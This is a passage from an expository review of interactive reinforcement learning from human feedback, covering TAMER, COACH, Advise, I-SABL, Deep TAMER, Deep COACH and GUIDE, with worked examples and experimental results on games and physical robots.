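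In a larger task, an agent cannot recalculate the value of every state 40 times per step, so it has to concentrate on states it can soon reach. Generous praise then causes a different problem. Tiles near the agent have positive values because the trainer has praised it there, while distant tiles still have their starting value of 0. The agent stays where it has already earned praise, so the trainer has little chance to reward it near the goal. When Knox and Stone tested a planner of this kind in the continuing maze, the median agent took 250 steps to first reach the goal, compared with 70 for VI-TAMER.

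They recommended myopic learning for practical applications at the time and far-sighted learning as a direction for research. The trainer of a practical system would therefore still have to judge every turn.

### Better or worse than usual

MacGlashan and colleagues suspected that the meaning of a press depends on how the agent has been behaving. They asked people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. A bad dog walked straight across the green tiles, an "alright" dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. After every step, participants moved a slider between -50 and +50, with labels that ranged from a mild electric shock to praise and treats.

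The dog was in fact following a script. For two rounds it behaved badly, alright or well, depending on the group. In the third round, every dog took the detour. The researchers compared the ratings for the first step of that round, which was identical for everyone:

| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | -18.3 | -23.5 |
| Good | -10.8 | -18 |

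People tended to reward the step if the dog had been bad before and to punish it otherwise. No model that assigns one fixed number to each action can fit these ratings.

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that a signal resembles an advantage, a quantity that reinforcement learning researchers already used:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s)

Q(s, a) is the discounted total of future reward if the agent takes action a now and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the average of Q over the actions the policy would choose. Suppose the bad route is worth 0, the detour 6 and the best route 10. The detour's advantage, Q minus V, is about +6 for a dog that almost always takes the bad route and about -4 for one that almost always takes the best route.

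The ratings fit this idea only partly. A dog that always takes the detour is doing no better or worse than usual, so its advantage is 0, yet people punished it at least as harshly as they punished the dog that had got worse. The experiment shows that signals depend on the agent's recent behaviour, but participants also seem to have compared the dog with a fixed standard.

The advantage explains why trainers give less feedback as training goes on, a decline other researchers had also observed. Once an agent nearly always takes the right action, that action is barely better than the agent's usual behavior, so its advantage approaches 0. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledged that fatigue would also make people give less feedback.

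In Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH), the agent stores its policy as adjustable numbers θ (theta), which determine the probability π(a|s) of taking each action a in each state s. Every signal from the trainer changes these numbers directly, and the agent does not learn a model of the trainer.

The update rule comes from asking how to change θ so that the policy does better on average. In a single state, the average result is a sum over the available actions:

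ρ = Σ π(a|s) Q(s, a)

The gradient of ρ, written ∇ρ, is the direction in which a small change to θ raises ρ fastest. With the values Q held fixed, it is

∇ρ = Σ ∇π(a|s) Q(s, a)

The agent can't calculate this sum because it tries only one action at a time. But by the rules of calculus, ∇π equals π × ∇log π, which gives

∇ρ = Σ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) Q(s, a)

This is an average of ∇log π × Q in which each action counts as often as the agent takes it. The agent can therefore follow the gradient, on average, just by acting and making a small correction after each action. In COACH, the trainer's signal f takes the place of Q:

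θ ← θ + α f ∇log π(a|s)

The signal can also be an advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s). Subtracting V(s) from every Q leaves the gradient unchanged, because the difference is V(s) × Σ ∇π(a|s), which is 0 since the probabilities always add up to 1. For tasks with many states, a theorem by Richard Sutton and colleagues gives the same formula, with each state weighted by how often and how soon the policy reaches it. MacGlashan and colleagues wrote the update with ∇π/π, which equals ∇log π. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) uses the ∇log π form for updates with an advantage.

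For example, an agent might start by choosing between two actions with equal probability. It keeps one preference number for each action and uses a standard formula, the softmax, to turn the difference between them into probabilities. With a step size of 0.5, one approval raises the probability of the action it took from 50 to about 62 percent, and one disapproval lowers it to about 38 percent. If the probability is already 95 percent, an approval raises it only to about 95.2 percent. Approval never makes an action less likely, so the robot with the ball and the cylinder would have kept still. A signal of 0 changes nothing, so a satisfied trainer can stop pressing.

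COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve, if the trainer's signals are right on average. That is, the expected signal must equal Q(s, a) minus an amount that can vary between states but not between actions in the same state. Mistakes that cancel out do no lasting harm, but consistently overrating one action does. To give true advantages, a trainer would also have to know how likely the agent is to choose each action, which people can only estimate by watching it.

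COACH can learn the wrong behavior from trainers who use a different scheme. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) considers a trainer who scores each place the agent reaches and leaves the agent to add up the scores. One path earns 10 at once, and the other earns 4 and then 10. The paths are equally good at a discount factor of 0.6, because 4 + 0.6 × 10 = 10, and the first is better at any lower factor. But COACH's update has no discount factor, so later signals count in full toward earlier actions. The second path is therefore valued at 14, and the agent chooses it.

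Shah and colleagues fixed this by multiplying each signal by γ^t, where t is the number of steps since the start of the episode. They proved that the result, E-COACH, converges when the signals are immediate rewards, advantages, or 1 for right and 0 for wrong. For right-or-wrong signals, however, the proof assumes that a perfect agent keeps receiving 1s forever. In a corridor where the task ends at the dock, going straight there from tile 1 earns at most 4. Shuttling earns a 1 on every second step, which adds up to about 50 at a discount factor of 0.99, so the loop problem returns.

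### Evidence about the right action

Praise can't pile up in this way if the agent uses it only to work out which action is correct. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping* (2013), built an algorithm called Advise on this idea. It assumes that the trainer knows the right action in each state but that each "right" or "wrong" label is correct only with probability C. If Δ is the number of "right" labels for an action minus the number of "wrong" ones, the probability that the action is right is

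C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 - C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8, one approval gives an 80 percent probability that the action is right. Three approvals and one disapproval give 94 percent, and two of each give 50 percent. If C is 0.5, the labels are no better than coin tosses and don't change the probability. When the agent assumes that only one action per state is right, it also uses the labels for the other actions.

Advise also lets an agent learn from task reward and the trainer's labels together, by multiplying the action probabilities derived from each. Suppose the agent's own experience gives left 70 percent and right 30 percent, while the trainer's labels give left 20 percent and right 80 percent. The products are 0.14 for left and 0.24 for right, so the agent goes right about 63 percent of the time. The more labels the agent has for a state, the more they outweigh its own experience there.

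Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. They used a program to simulate the trainer so they could control how often it gave feedback and how often the feedback was correct. They compared Advise with three methods that turn feedback into numerical rewards. On their scale, 0 meant no improvement over an agent without a trainer and 1 was the maximum. With constant, perfect feedback, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while the best of the other methods scored 0.58 and 0.16. When the trainer gave feedback on half the steps and was correct 80 percent of the time, Advise still scored highest in Frogger, but one of the other methods did better in Pac-Man.

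In a larger Frogger game with more than 33,000 states, Advise still helped at that level of feedback, while the other three methods made almost no difference. The researchers had kept the settings from the small game, and those three methods need new settings for each task, whereas Advise needs only an estimate of C. But the simulated trainer suited Advise well, because its error rate was constant, its standard for judging actions never changed, and it was always clear which action its feedback referred to.

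Advise would adjust slowly to a trainer whose standards rise. Someone teaching a dog to spin might approve ten times when it turns its head, and then want more. After five disapprovals, Δ is still 5, and with C = 0.8 the algorithm still assigns a 99.9 percent probability that turning the head is the right action. That probability would fall to 50 percent only after ten disapprovals. A clicker trainer would normally stop clicking instead of scolding, and silence doesn't change Advise's estimate of what the trainer wants.

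### What silence can tell an agent

Silence carries information if a trainer uses it consistently. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (2015), Loftin, Peng and colleagues had people teach a virtual dog to chase away rats, which appeared every two seconds at one of twelve points around the screen. The dog ran towards one of the four edges, and the trainer could reward it, punish it or do nothing.

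The researchers sorted 227 training sessions by whether the trainer responded to more than half of the dog's correct moves and to more than half of its mistakes. In 125 sessions, trainers usually rewarded correct moves but did not respond to mistakes. In 93, they usually responded to both. In only six sessions, they usually punished mistakes and ignored correct moves, and in three they were mostly silent.

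Many of these people came from dog-training groups, whose members often work with rewards alone. When people recruited on Mechanical Turk trained the same dog, only 25 of 178 sessions followed the reward-only pattern, and 151 were balanced. How much an agent can learn from silence therefore depends heavily on who is training it.

The calculation uses three probabilities. The trainer misjudges an action with probability ε (epsilon), stays silent after an action that looks correct with probability μ+, and stays silent after one that looks wrong with probability μ-. The chance of silence is then

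- after a correct action: (1 - ε)μ+ + εμ-
- after a wrong action: εμ+ + (1 - ε)μ-

A trainer who mostly rewards might have μ+ = 0.1, μ- = 0.9 and ε = 0.05. Silence then follows a correct action 14 percent of the time and a wrong one 86 percent. If the agent considers an action equally likely to be right or wrong, one silence lowers the probability that it is right to 14 percent. For a trainer who mostly punishes, with the two μ values swapped, one silence raises it to 86 percent. If the two μ values are equal, silence leaves the probability unchanged.

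An agent does not know in advance whether a trainer's silence signals approval or disapproval. Loftin and colleagues' I-SABL algorithm infers this during training. Once the trainer's feedback has shown the correct action in some situations, the algorithm can check whether the trainer tends to stay silent after correct actions or after mistakes. It then uses this pattern to interpret silence in other situations.

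The researchers first tested a simpler version, SABL, which they set to ignore silence. It learned a fully correct policy in 53 percent of sessions. An agent that averaged numerical signals and also ignored silence, much like TAMER, did so in 17 percent, and one that counted silence as 0 did so in 19 percent. Because SABL ignored silence, its lead must have come from other differences, such as treating signals as evidence and using only the last signal for each move, which let trainers correct a mistake.

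A second comparison measured the value of silence. I-SABL needed significantly fewer moves than SABL to learn a fully correct policy. The two did not clearly differ at the halfway or three-quarter mark, probably because I-SABL first needs enough presses to infer the trainer's habits. This is good evidence that silence can reduce a trainer's effort, at least when many trainers mostly reward. However, the task was easy for this purpose because the dog's choice never affected which rat came next.

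The approach fails when the trainer leaves. If a trainer who mostly rewards steps away when the agent is 95 percent sure of an action, one silence lowers its confidence to about 76 percent and a second to about 33 percent. The agent then starts to abandon a correct action that nobody has criticised. Knox and Stone's rule of ignoring silence prevents this.

### How people teach with reward

*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) tested what people expect a learner to do with reward and punishment. It used a virtual animal-training task for which two theories predicted different signals. If teachers expect the animal to maximise its rewards, they should avoid creating loops that yield a net reward. In the corridor, they would make the punishment for rolling back at least as large as the reward for rolling forward. If teachers expect the animal to take each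 signal as a comment on its action, they have no reason to balance the totals. Two experiments supported the second theory, one in which people judged isolated actions and one in which they responded to a learner over time.

Ho, Cushman and colleagues drew the same conclusion in *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements* (2019). People also seem to interpret the signals they receive as communication. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (2021), Sarin, Ho and colleagues found that people expect a harmless punishment that conveys a message to work as well as a harmful one.

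These findings are evidence against adding up human signals as ordinary reward. They don't show whether a trainer's signal grades an action, compares it with past behaviour or marks it right or wrong, and one trainer may switch between these. In the first of Loftin and colleagues' two volunteer studies, about 7 percent of sessions began with mostly rewards and ended with both rewards and punishments, perhaps because mistakes stood out more once the dog was usually right. Theory offers limited help with such changes. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) notes that the classical guarantees for adding signals to a task reward apply when those signals are fixed, and that researchers still don't know how fast signals can change before learning becomes unstable.

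Thomaz and Breazeal found that their trainers sometimes gave rewards to encourage an action that the agent had not yet taken. In the corridor, the robot might roll back from tile 3 to tile 2, and the trainer might press the approval button to urge it forward. Whether the agent treats the press as a grade, a point of reward, a sign of improvement or evidence, it will credit the press to the move it has just made and learn to roll back.

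## Larger tasks: image inputs and added task reward

The Tetris and Mountain Car agents used features that researchers had chosen for them. A robot with a camera, or a program that plays a video game from the screen, starts from an image, which is a long list of brightness values. The agent has to work out what in the image the trainer is reacting to.

TAMER's original model, a weighted sum, is badly suited to this. In Tetris an extra hole is bad on almost any board, so one weight can express it. A single pixel has no such fixed meaning. Suppose a bowler in a video game stands at the top or the bottom of the lane, and one pin is left, also at the top or the bottom. The trainer approves of a throw (+1) if the bowler and the pin are level and disapproves (-1) if they are not. The model has a weight for each of four spots on the screen: bowler at the top (a), bowler at the bottom (b), pin at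 the top (c) and pin at the bottom (d). To predict the trainer's signals, it would need

- a + c = 1 and b + d = 1
- a + d = -1 and b + c = -1

The equations in the upper line add up to a + b + c + d = 2, and those in the lower line add up to a + b + c + d = -2. No weights can satisfy both, however many signals the trainer gives.

A neural network can make this prediction. It computes several layers of weighted sums and applies a nonlinear function between layers, such as replacing every negative number with 0. One unit can then respond only when the bowler and the pin are both at the top, and another only when both are at the bottom.

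### Deep TAMER

Neural networks usually need a lot of data. In 2017, programs that learned Atari games from the screen trained on tens of millions of video frames, while a human trainer gives perhaps a thousand signals in a session. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) got a network to learn from that few signals and tested it on the Atari game Bowling.

Warnell and colleagues' agent receives the two most recent screens, each 160 by 160 pixels, for a total of 51,200 brightness values. Before human training begins, a neural network called an encoder learns to compress these to 100 numbers. It is trained together with a decoder, a mirror-image network that reconstructs the screens from the 100 numbers. Warnell and colleagues collected screens by running the game with random actions, then adjusted both networks to make the reconstructions as close to the originals as they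 could. They then froze the encoder and used it without the decoder.

This pretraining sets 76,035 of the model's parameters without any human signals. The trainer's signals only have to set the roughly 2,000 parameters of a small network on top, which has two layers of 16 units and one output per action. Because the encoder learns before anyone has shown what matters, and its training counts every pixel equally, it could lose a small ball and keep a large patch of background.

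Deep TAMER also has to match each signal to the right steps. It uses an assumed distribution of human delays, as the Mountain Car agent did, but Knox and Stone had blended the recent steps into one example. In Deep TAMER every recent step becomes an example of its own, with the trainer's full signal h as its label. Training then reduces the loss, a measure of error, which for each example is

w × (Ĥ(s, a) - h)²

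Here w is the probability that the signal refers to that step. Warnell and colleagues assumed that all delays between 0.2 and 4 seconds are equally likely. The game ran at about 20 steps per second, so one signal labels about 76 steps, each with a weight of about 0.013.

Trainers gave roughly one signal every 25 steps, or every 1.25 seconds. Most steps therefore get labels from about three different signals, which can conflict. If bad steering follows a good throw, the throw also receives some of the negative feedback. Good steering will follow the same throw on other rolls, so the network may average out such errors.

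The original TAMER agent used each signal for one correction and then discarded it. Deep TAMER stores every signal with the steps it may refer to. Each new signal corrects the network immediately, and every ten steps the agent also learns from a random batch of stored signals. Over 100 steps, the network gets ten corrections from stored signals and about four from new ones.

Replaying old signals makes better use of the trainer's time, but it weakens TAMER's gradual forgetting of outdated praise. Deep TAMER's store of signals has no size limit, so it can keep replaying praise for a clumsy early throw until the session ends.

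### Fifteen minutes of Bowling

Nine people trained Deep TAMER agents. Each first played two games of Bowling, practised giving feedback for ten minutes, and then trained a fresh agent for 15 minutes, typically giving about 1,000 signals. Five people followed the same procedure with the original TAMER, whose weighted sum took the same images as input.

The agent could move the bowler up or down, bowl, or do nothing. While the ball rolled, the agent could use up or down once to make it curve. The maximum score was 270.

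The original TAMER agents learned nothing useful. Double DQN and A3C, two leading algorithms that learned from the game's score, also learned nothing useful in the same 15 minutes. Both had failed at Bowling even with 50 to 100 million steps of training, probably because the score gives so little information about individual actions. Several programs that learned from the score had reached only 35 to 70 points after days of training.

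The average Deep TAMER agent overtook the trainers' average after 7 minutes and a professional game tester's after 15. Six of the nine agents ended up better than their trainers, and the other three matched theirs. In *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) took this as support for the idea that a trainer's skill at a task does not limit the agent, though the trainer's skill at giving feedback might.

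Two games give only a rough measure of how well someone bowls, so the professional's score is the more informative comparison. A bigger weakness is that these results all come from one game with four actions. A roll depends on very few decisions, mainly where to stand and when to curve the ball. The scene also hardly changes, so random play probably covered most of the images the encoder would need. Bowling was also a game on which the competing reinforcement learning methods did unusually badly. Reinforcement learning has since caught up. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games of a common Atari test set, including Bowling, though it needed billions of frames.

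### Deep COACH

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended COACH to image inputs, as Deep TAMER had done for TAMER. The resulting method, Deep COACH, also uses a frozen encoder and a store of past feedback. Each stored entry is a sequence of up to ten steps that ends with a feedback signal, and the signal counts most for the latest steps.

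COACH changes the agent's action probabilities directly, which caused trouble when the inputs were images. Arumugam and colleagues found that the original COACH agent sometimes got stuck repeating one action because its probability had risen so high that no amount of feedback could lower it. They added a term to the update that pulls the probabilities towards equality. The agent always takes the most probable action, and because the probabilities stay close, a few signals are enough to change which action that is.

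They tested this in a room in the video game Minecraft, with the game slowed to a fifth of its normal speed. The agent could go forward, turn left or turn right. It learned two separate tasks, walking to a gold block and patrolling the walls clockwise, each with fewer than 100 signals in 10 to 15 minutes. A Deep TAMER agent also learned to find the block but needed many more signals before its behaviour began to change. On patrol it sometimes got stuck alternating between left and right turns, because successive signals overlapped and labelled both turns.

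Both trainers were among the paper's authors, and the team had informally tuned the settings beforehand. The result shows what Deep COACH can do with expert trainers, but it is weak evidence that the method beats Deep TAMER with other trainers.

### Adding a task reward

Neither system uses a task reward, even where one exists. In Mountain Car, the obvious reward is -1 for every step until the car reaches the top. This defines the goal exactly but doesn't show the agent how to reach it. A human trainer can give good guidance from the start, but makes mistakes and gets bored. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, compared eight ways of using task reward and human feedback together.

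In these experiments, the trainer has already finished, and the agent learns from the task reward with Sarsa while also using the trainer's human reward model, Ĥ. Knox and Stone took two such models from their Mountain Car experiment, the best of the nineteen trainers' models and one of middling quality. They ran each combined agent for 500 Mountain Car episodes and repeated every run at least 30 times.

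In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) retested the four combinations that had done well enough for further study. They used Mountain Car and a second task, cart pole, in which the agent moves a cart to balance a pole and earns +1 for every step the pole stays upright. In the table, R is the task reward, Q is the agent's estimate of the total reward that will follow an action, and β (beta) sets how much influence the trainer's model has.

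| Technique | What the agent does | Mountain Car | Cart pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding to reward | Learns from R + β·Ĥ | Better than Sarsa alone | About the same as Sarsa alone |
| Adding to values | Uses Q + β·Ĥ both to choose actions and to learn | Better than Sarsa alone | Better than Sarsa alone |
| Biasing action choice | Takes the action with the highest Q + β·Ĥ, but learns from R only | Among the best two | Among the best two |
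| Sharing control | Takes the action Ĥ ranks highest with probability β, otherwise its own choice | Among the best two | Among the best two |

On both tasks, action biasing and control sharing outperformed Sarsa and an agent that only followed the trainer's model, both over the whole run and at its end. No other technique passed all of these tests.

To see how biasing works, suppose a Mountain Car agent expects a total of -90 if it accelerates left and -88 if it accelerates right. The trainer's model predicts +0.8 for left and -0.4 for right. With β = 10, the totals are

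- left: -90 + 10 × 0.8 = -82
- right: -88 + 10 × (-0.4) = -92

The agent goes left, as the trainer would have wanted. In the 2010 experiments the weight shrank by 2 percent after every trip, so if the agent's estimates stayed the same, it would switch to its own preference, right, after 89 trips. In practice the estimates would change as the agent found out what happens when it goes left. If the trainer was correct, the estimate for left rises and the agent keeps going left without help. If the trainer was wrong, the agent has lost some time but has learned nothing false.

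When Ĥ is added to the reward, the agent learns to estimate a mixture of task reward and praise, so the positive circuits problem can return, at least until β has shrunk. With biasing, the agent compares predictions of praise when it chooses an action but doesn't count them as reward. Adding Ĥ to the reward also guides the agent less directly, since it has to try an action and update its estimate before the advice affects its next choice. Across all four techniques, Knox and Stone found that the agent did better the more directly the human model affected the choice of action, and worse the more it affected the learning.

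The other four combinations from 2010 did less well. The two worst of the eight were one that gave the agent Ĥ's prediction as an extra input and one that added an action meaning "do what the trainer's model prefers". Starting Sarsa's estimates from Ĥ helped a little. So did a bonus for moving to states that Ĥ rated more highly, but only with the better of the two models. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers' signals rank the actions within a state but carry little information about which states are good.

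Sarsa's initial estimates mattered a great deal. On its own, Sarsa did best when they all began at 0. Every real result in Mountain Car is worse than that, so the estimate for an action falls after the agent tries it, and the agent moves on to one it has not tried. This makes it explore thoroughly, but it backfires when a trainer's model steers the agent. The agent keeps taking the recommended actions, and their estimates fall towards their true values of around -100. The estimates for actions the trainer disliked stay near 0 because the agent seldom tries them, so the agent rates those actions highest once the trainer's influence fades.

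Knox and Stone fixed this by starting the estimates at about -120, a little worse than a good driver achieves, so that following good advice produced better results than estimated. Nearly all the combinations that then beat Sarsa after 500 trips also beat Sarsa agents that had made 1,000. The trainer's help had therefore improved the final policy as well as saving time at the beginning.

### Stepping in while the agent learns

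In 2012 Knox and Stone also let the trainer intervene at any time during reinforcement learning. A weight that shrinks on a fixed schedule doesn't suit this, because the agent should listen to the trainer most where the trainer has just been teaching. They therefore gave each region of the state space a freshness value e between 0 and 1. The value rises when the trainer teaches there, and all the values fade when nobody is teaching. The regions overlap, and f measures how strongly the current state belongs to each one. The weight of the trainer's model is then

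β = c × (e1·f1 + e2·f2 + ...) / (f1 + f2 + ...)

where c is the maximum weight. With c = 100, which they used for biasing in Mountain Car, a car that is 90 percent in a freshly taught region and 10 percent in an untaught one gets β = 90. If it drives somewhere with a freshness of only 0.05, β drops to 5 and the agent mostly follows what it has learned from the task reward.

Sharing control here makes the agent switch abruptly between the trainer's preferences and its own. Good and bad actions then follow each other so quickly that a person watching finds them hard to judge.

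Knox or Stone did the training, in sessions of about 8 minutes for Mountain Car and 15 for cart pole. Agents with human help did better than Sarsa in every condition, though with three runs per condition the differences were not statistically significant. Even the smallest gain in cart pole almost doubled the reward. Help was most useful at the very beginning. When the trainer joined late, building on what the agent had already learned was still generally better than starting again.

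### GUIDE

In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) combined image inputs, human signals and task reward in one system. They recruited 50 people who knew nothing about the tasks or the algorithm, whereas most comparable studies had used fewer than ten trainers, often the designers themselves.

GUIDE's trainers hover the mouse pointer over a window instead of pressing keys. The pointer's position gives the agent a score between -1 and 1 at every step, so trainers can express mild approval. Continuous scoring also makes delays in feedback simpler to handle. GUIDE shifts all the scores back in time, by 2 seconds in one task and 1 second in the others, because those values worked best when the researchers tried it themselves.

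The price is that a trainer can no longer be silent, since a pointer at rest presumably keeps giving its last score.

The agents learned three tasks on a platform for research on human-AI teams that Zhang, Ji and Chen (2024) had presented in *CREW*:

- In a modified version of Bowling, the agent sets three numbers for each roll: where the ball starts, when it begins to curve and in which direction. Its task reward is the number of pins it hits.
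- In Find Treasure, it has up to 15 seconds to reach a treasure in a maze, and it can see only the parts it has explored.
- In Hide-and-Seek, it chases an opponent through a maze. The opponent follows fixed rules and moves away when the agent comes near.

In both mazes, the agent gets 10 points for reaching its target and loses 1 point at every step. The reward is sparse because the step penalty is the same everywhere, so it doesn't help the agent locate the target.

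In the mazes, the agent chooses a point to head for. TAMER runs every possible action through a model and picks the best, but here there are too many possible points to do that. GUIDE instead uses DDPG, a reinforcement learning algorithm with one network that proposes an action and another that estimates the action's long-term value. GUIDE adds the trainer's score to the task reward at every step and trains the agent to maximise the total over time, with a discount factor of 0.99.

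This technique did worst of the four in Knox and Stone's 2012 comparison, and nearly all their agents failed at this discount factor when they learned from human reward alone. The step penalty may explain why it worked in the mazes. A trainer can give at most +1 per step and the task subtracts 1, so an agent that wanders under constant approval earns no net reward and can gain only by reaching the target.

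### What ten minutes of scoring achieved

Each trainer guided an agent for ten minutes per task, and the agent then trained alone for ten more. In the two mazes, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30 percent higher than that of DDPG without a trainer, and GUIDE reached DDPG's level in half the time. With the same amount of human time, GUIDE's success rate was also up to 50 percent higher than that of a Deep TAMER agent that Zhang and colleagues had adapted to continuous actions. Across all 50 trainers, GUIDE led Deep TAMER by as much as 40 percentage points.

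Zhang and colleagues found that after two minutes of feedback, GUIDE's agents were uncovering the maze faster than DDPG's. The difference disappeared later in training, which suggests that people mainly helped the agents learn to explore sooner.

In Bowling, all the methods performed about equally well, including DDPG without a trainer. This modified game is easier to learn from its score than the Atari version, because the agent makes one decision per roll and then sees how many pins fell. In the Atari version, the agent makes many small decisions before it scores, and human signals gave Deep TAMER a large lead. How much a trainer adds therefore depends heavily on how informative the task reward is.

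Unlike Deep TAMER, GUIDE also learned from the task reward, so the gap between them could come from that reward or from the use of a pointer instead of two keys. The comparison with DDPG is cleaner because GUIDE and DDPG used the same learning algorithm and task reward.

While the trainer scores the agent's steps, a neural network learns to predict the scores, and after ten minutes it replaces the trainer. The network is a human reward model like TAMER's, but the agent uses its scores as reward instead of choosing actions directly from them. An accurate network could greatly reduce the human attention needed, because it could supervise training for hours after the person leaves. Zhang and colleagues showed examples of it giving sensible scores in new situations. The agents' later improvement is harder to interpret because they were still receiving the task reward and might have improved without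 the network.

### Some trainers do better than others

Before the training sessions, all 50 people took six short cognitive tests. They lined up a ball with a target by eye, clicked when the screen changed colour, predicted where a moving ball would be a second later, mentally rotated shapes, fitted shapes together and recognised a maze from a video of someone moving through it. People who did better on these tests trained significantly better agents (p = 0.001). The two shape tests were the best predictors overall, and quick reactions correlated with success in Hide-and-Seek, where a late score is easily assigned to the wrong step.

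The 15 people with the highest test scores trained agents that came closer in performance to agents trained with an expert-written reward, which gave points for exploring and for getting nearer to the target. Zhang and colleagues ranked people by tests taken beforehand, so they did not pick this group for lucky training results, as may have happened with the best Mountain Car trainers. It is still unclear whether the tested abilities made the difference, because someone who tries hard at six tests may also watch an agent more carefully for ten minutes.

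The recordings from these sessions contain short sequences of three images with the agent's actions and the trainer's score. There are about two sequences per second, or some 1,200 per person for ten minutes in a maze. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) converted the scores into comparisons between moments a few seconds apart and used them to train new substitutes. They called the original study the largest human study of real-time guidance so far. They list only five minutes of Bowling per person, while the original paper gives ten.

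## Training physical robots

Most of the agents trained so far existed only in software. The main test of TAMER on a physical machine came in 2013, when Knox and colleagues trained Nexi, a humanoid robot on wheels at the MIT Media Lab, using only approval and disapproval.

Infrared cameras around the room tracked Nexi and an object that the trainer could move. The state had two features, the distance and the angle from the robot to the object. The robot's four actions were to turn left, turn right, move forward and stay still.

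The trainer held a presentation remote. One button gave +1 and another gave -1. A third switched learning on and off, so that the trainer could watch the current behaviour without changing it. A fourth switched learning off and made the robot stand still, for use when it was about to hit something.

With only two features, the agent could learn its human reward model by looking up similar situations instead of adjusting weights. To predict the signal for moving forward, it averages the labels from the most similar states in which it moved forward before. If it has n examples of an action, it uses the nearest √n, rounded down. More distant examples count for less because the agent multiplies each label by 1 - d/2, where d is the distance to that example on a scale set by the range of states seen so far. A second formula applies at very large distances.

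Suppose the agent has ten examples of moving forward, so it uses three. Two are approvals (+1) at distances of 0.1 and 0.2, and one is a disapproval (-1) at 0.4. The prediction is

(0.95 + 0.90 - 0.80) / 3 = 0.35

The multiplication pulls predictions towards 0, which is also the prediction for an action without examples, so a few harsh early signals are less likely to make the robot avoid an action altogether.

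The trainer taught five behaviours separately:

| Behaviour | What Nexi learned to do | Active training (minutes) | Whole session (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to | Face the object, drive up to it and stop just short | 27.3 | 38.5 |
| Keep conversational distance | Approach the object and stop about two feet away | 9.5 | 11.4 |
| Look away | Turn until it faces away from the object | 5.9 | 7.9 |
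| Toy tantrum | Stay still if the object is in front, otherwise turn from side to side | 4.7 | 6.9 |
| Magnetic control | Move away from an object behind its back, like a magnet repelled by another | 7.3 | 16.4 |

The learning program was the same each time, and only the trainer's signals and the object's movements changed. Earlier TAMER experiments had measured how well people could raise a fixed score, whereas this one showed that a person could teach one robot several behaviours without reprogramming it.

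The training times do not reliably measure how hard each behaviour was to teach. Keeping a conversational distance is almost the same task as going to the object, yet it took about a third of the time. "Go to" was trained first. Before training the other four behaviours, the trainer had gained another half day of practice and a better training strategy, and the researchers had fixed an equipment problem.

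The study's main limitation is that Knox himself was the only trainer. The MIT Media Lab's project page, *Training a Robot using Positive and Negative Reinforcement*, describes the system as intended for non-technical users, but the study did not test it with any.

### When the trainer and the robot disagree

Nearly all the unsuccessful sessions failed because the trainer misjudged what the robot was doing or sensing. One source of confusion was that Nexi needed time to change speed, so the trainer briefly kept seeing the old movement after the robot had chosen a new action. A signal meant for the old movement could then count towards the new action.

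Knox and colleagues made steps last 2.5 seconds for turns and 1.5 seconds for other actions, long enough for the trainer to see which action was under way. When several actions had the same predicted signal, the robot repeated its last one, which reduced confusing changes of action. Longer steps also gave the robot fewer decisions to learn from. Nexi took at most 40 steps a minute, and fewer than 200 in all of the toy tantrum training, far fewer than a Mountain Car agent takes.

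The most common cause of failure was the object moving out of the cameras' range. The robot then kept reacting to the object's last recorded position, and a trainer who didn't notice would punish actions that were correct for that position. Knox and colleagues added an alarm that sounded whenever the cameras lost the object, and the trainer then taught the remaining four behaviours in four consecutive sessions. A Tetris trainer doesn't have this problem, because the trainer and the agent get the same board.

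### Five behaviours in two minutes each

In MacGlashan and colleagues' experiment, the trainer knew less about what the robot perceived. Their TurtleBot, the wheeled robot from the ball-and-cylinder test, had a camera and chose among five movements every 33 milliseconds. It received hand-designed features that measured how much of the ball's pink and the cylinder's orange appeared in each part of the image. The trainer, one of the paper's authors, could not see these features and used a Nintendo Wii controller to give feedback of +1, +4 or -1.

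The robot learned with COACH, which uses each signal to change the action probabilities directly. It learned each of the five behaviours in less than two minutes, including the time to check that they worked. Three were simple responses to the ball: following it; backing away when it was near and turning away when it was far; and approaching when it was far and backing away when it was near.

The other two built on earlier lessons. For the first, the trainer taught the robot to approach the ball and then turn away from it, and separately to do the same with the cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot went back and forth between them. For the second, the trainer used a lure, as animal trainers do. The robot first learned to follow the ball, and the trainer then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and gave the robot a +4. After that, the robot drove to the cylinder without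 the ball to lead it.

The lure worked because a +4 gave credit to actions much further back in time than the other signals did. COACH first went back six steps, about 0.2 seconds, to allow for the trainer's reaction time, then gave each earlier step slightly less credit than the one after it. For a +1 or -1, the credit shrank by 5 percent per step, halving in less than half a second. For a +4, it shrank by only 0.01 percent per step, so an action from two minutes earlier still got about 70 percent of the credit. A +4 would also reinforce any mistakes made in that time, so it suits a moment when nearly everything the robot has just done was right.

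TAMER learned the three simple behaviours on the same robot but not the other two. It tended to forget old lessons when the trainer taught new ones. After learning about the cylinder, for example, it drifted off course on its way to the ball. It also could not credit one signal to a long series of actions.

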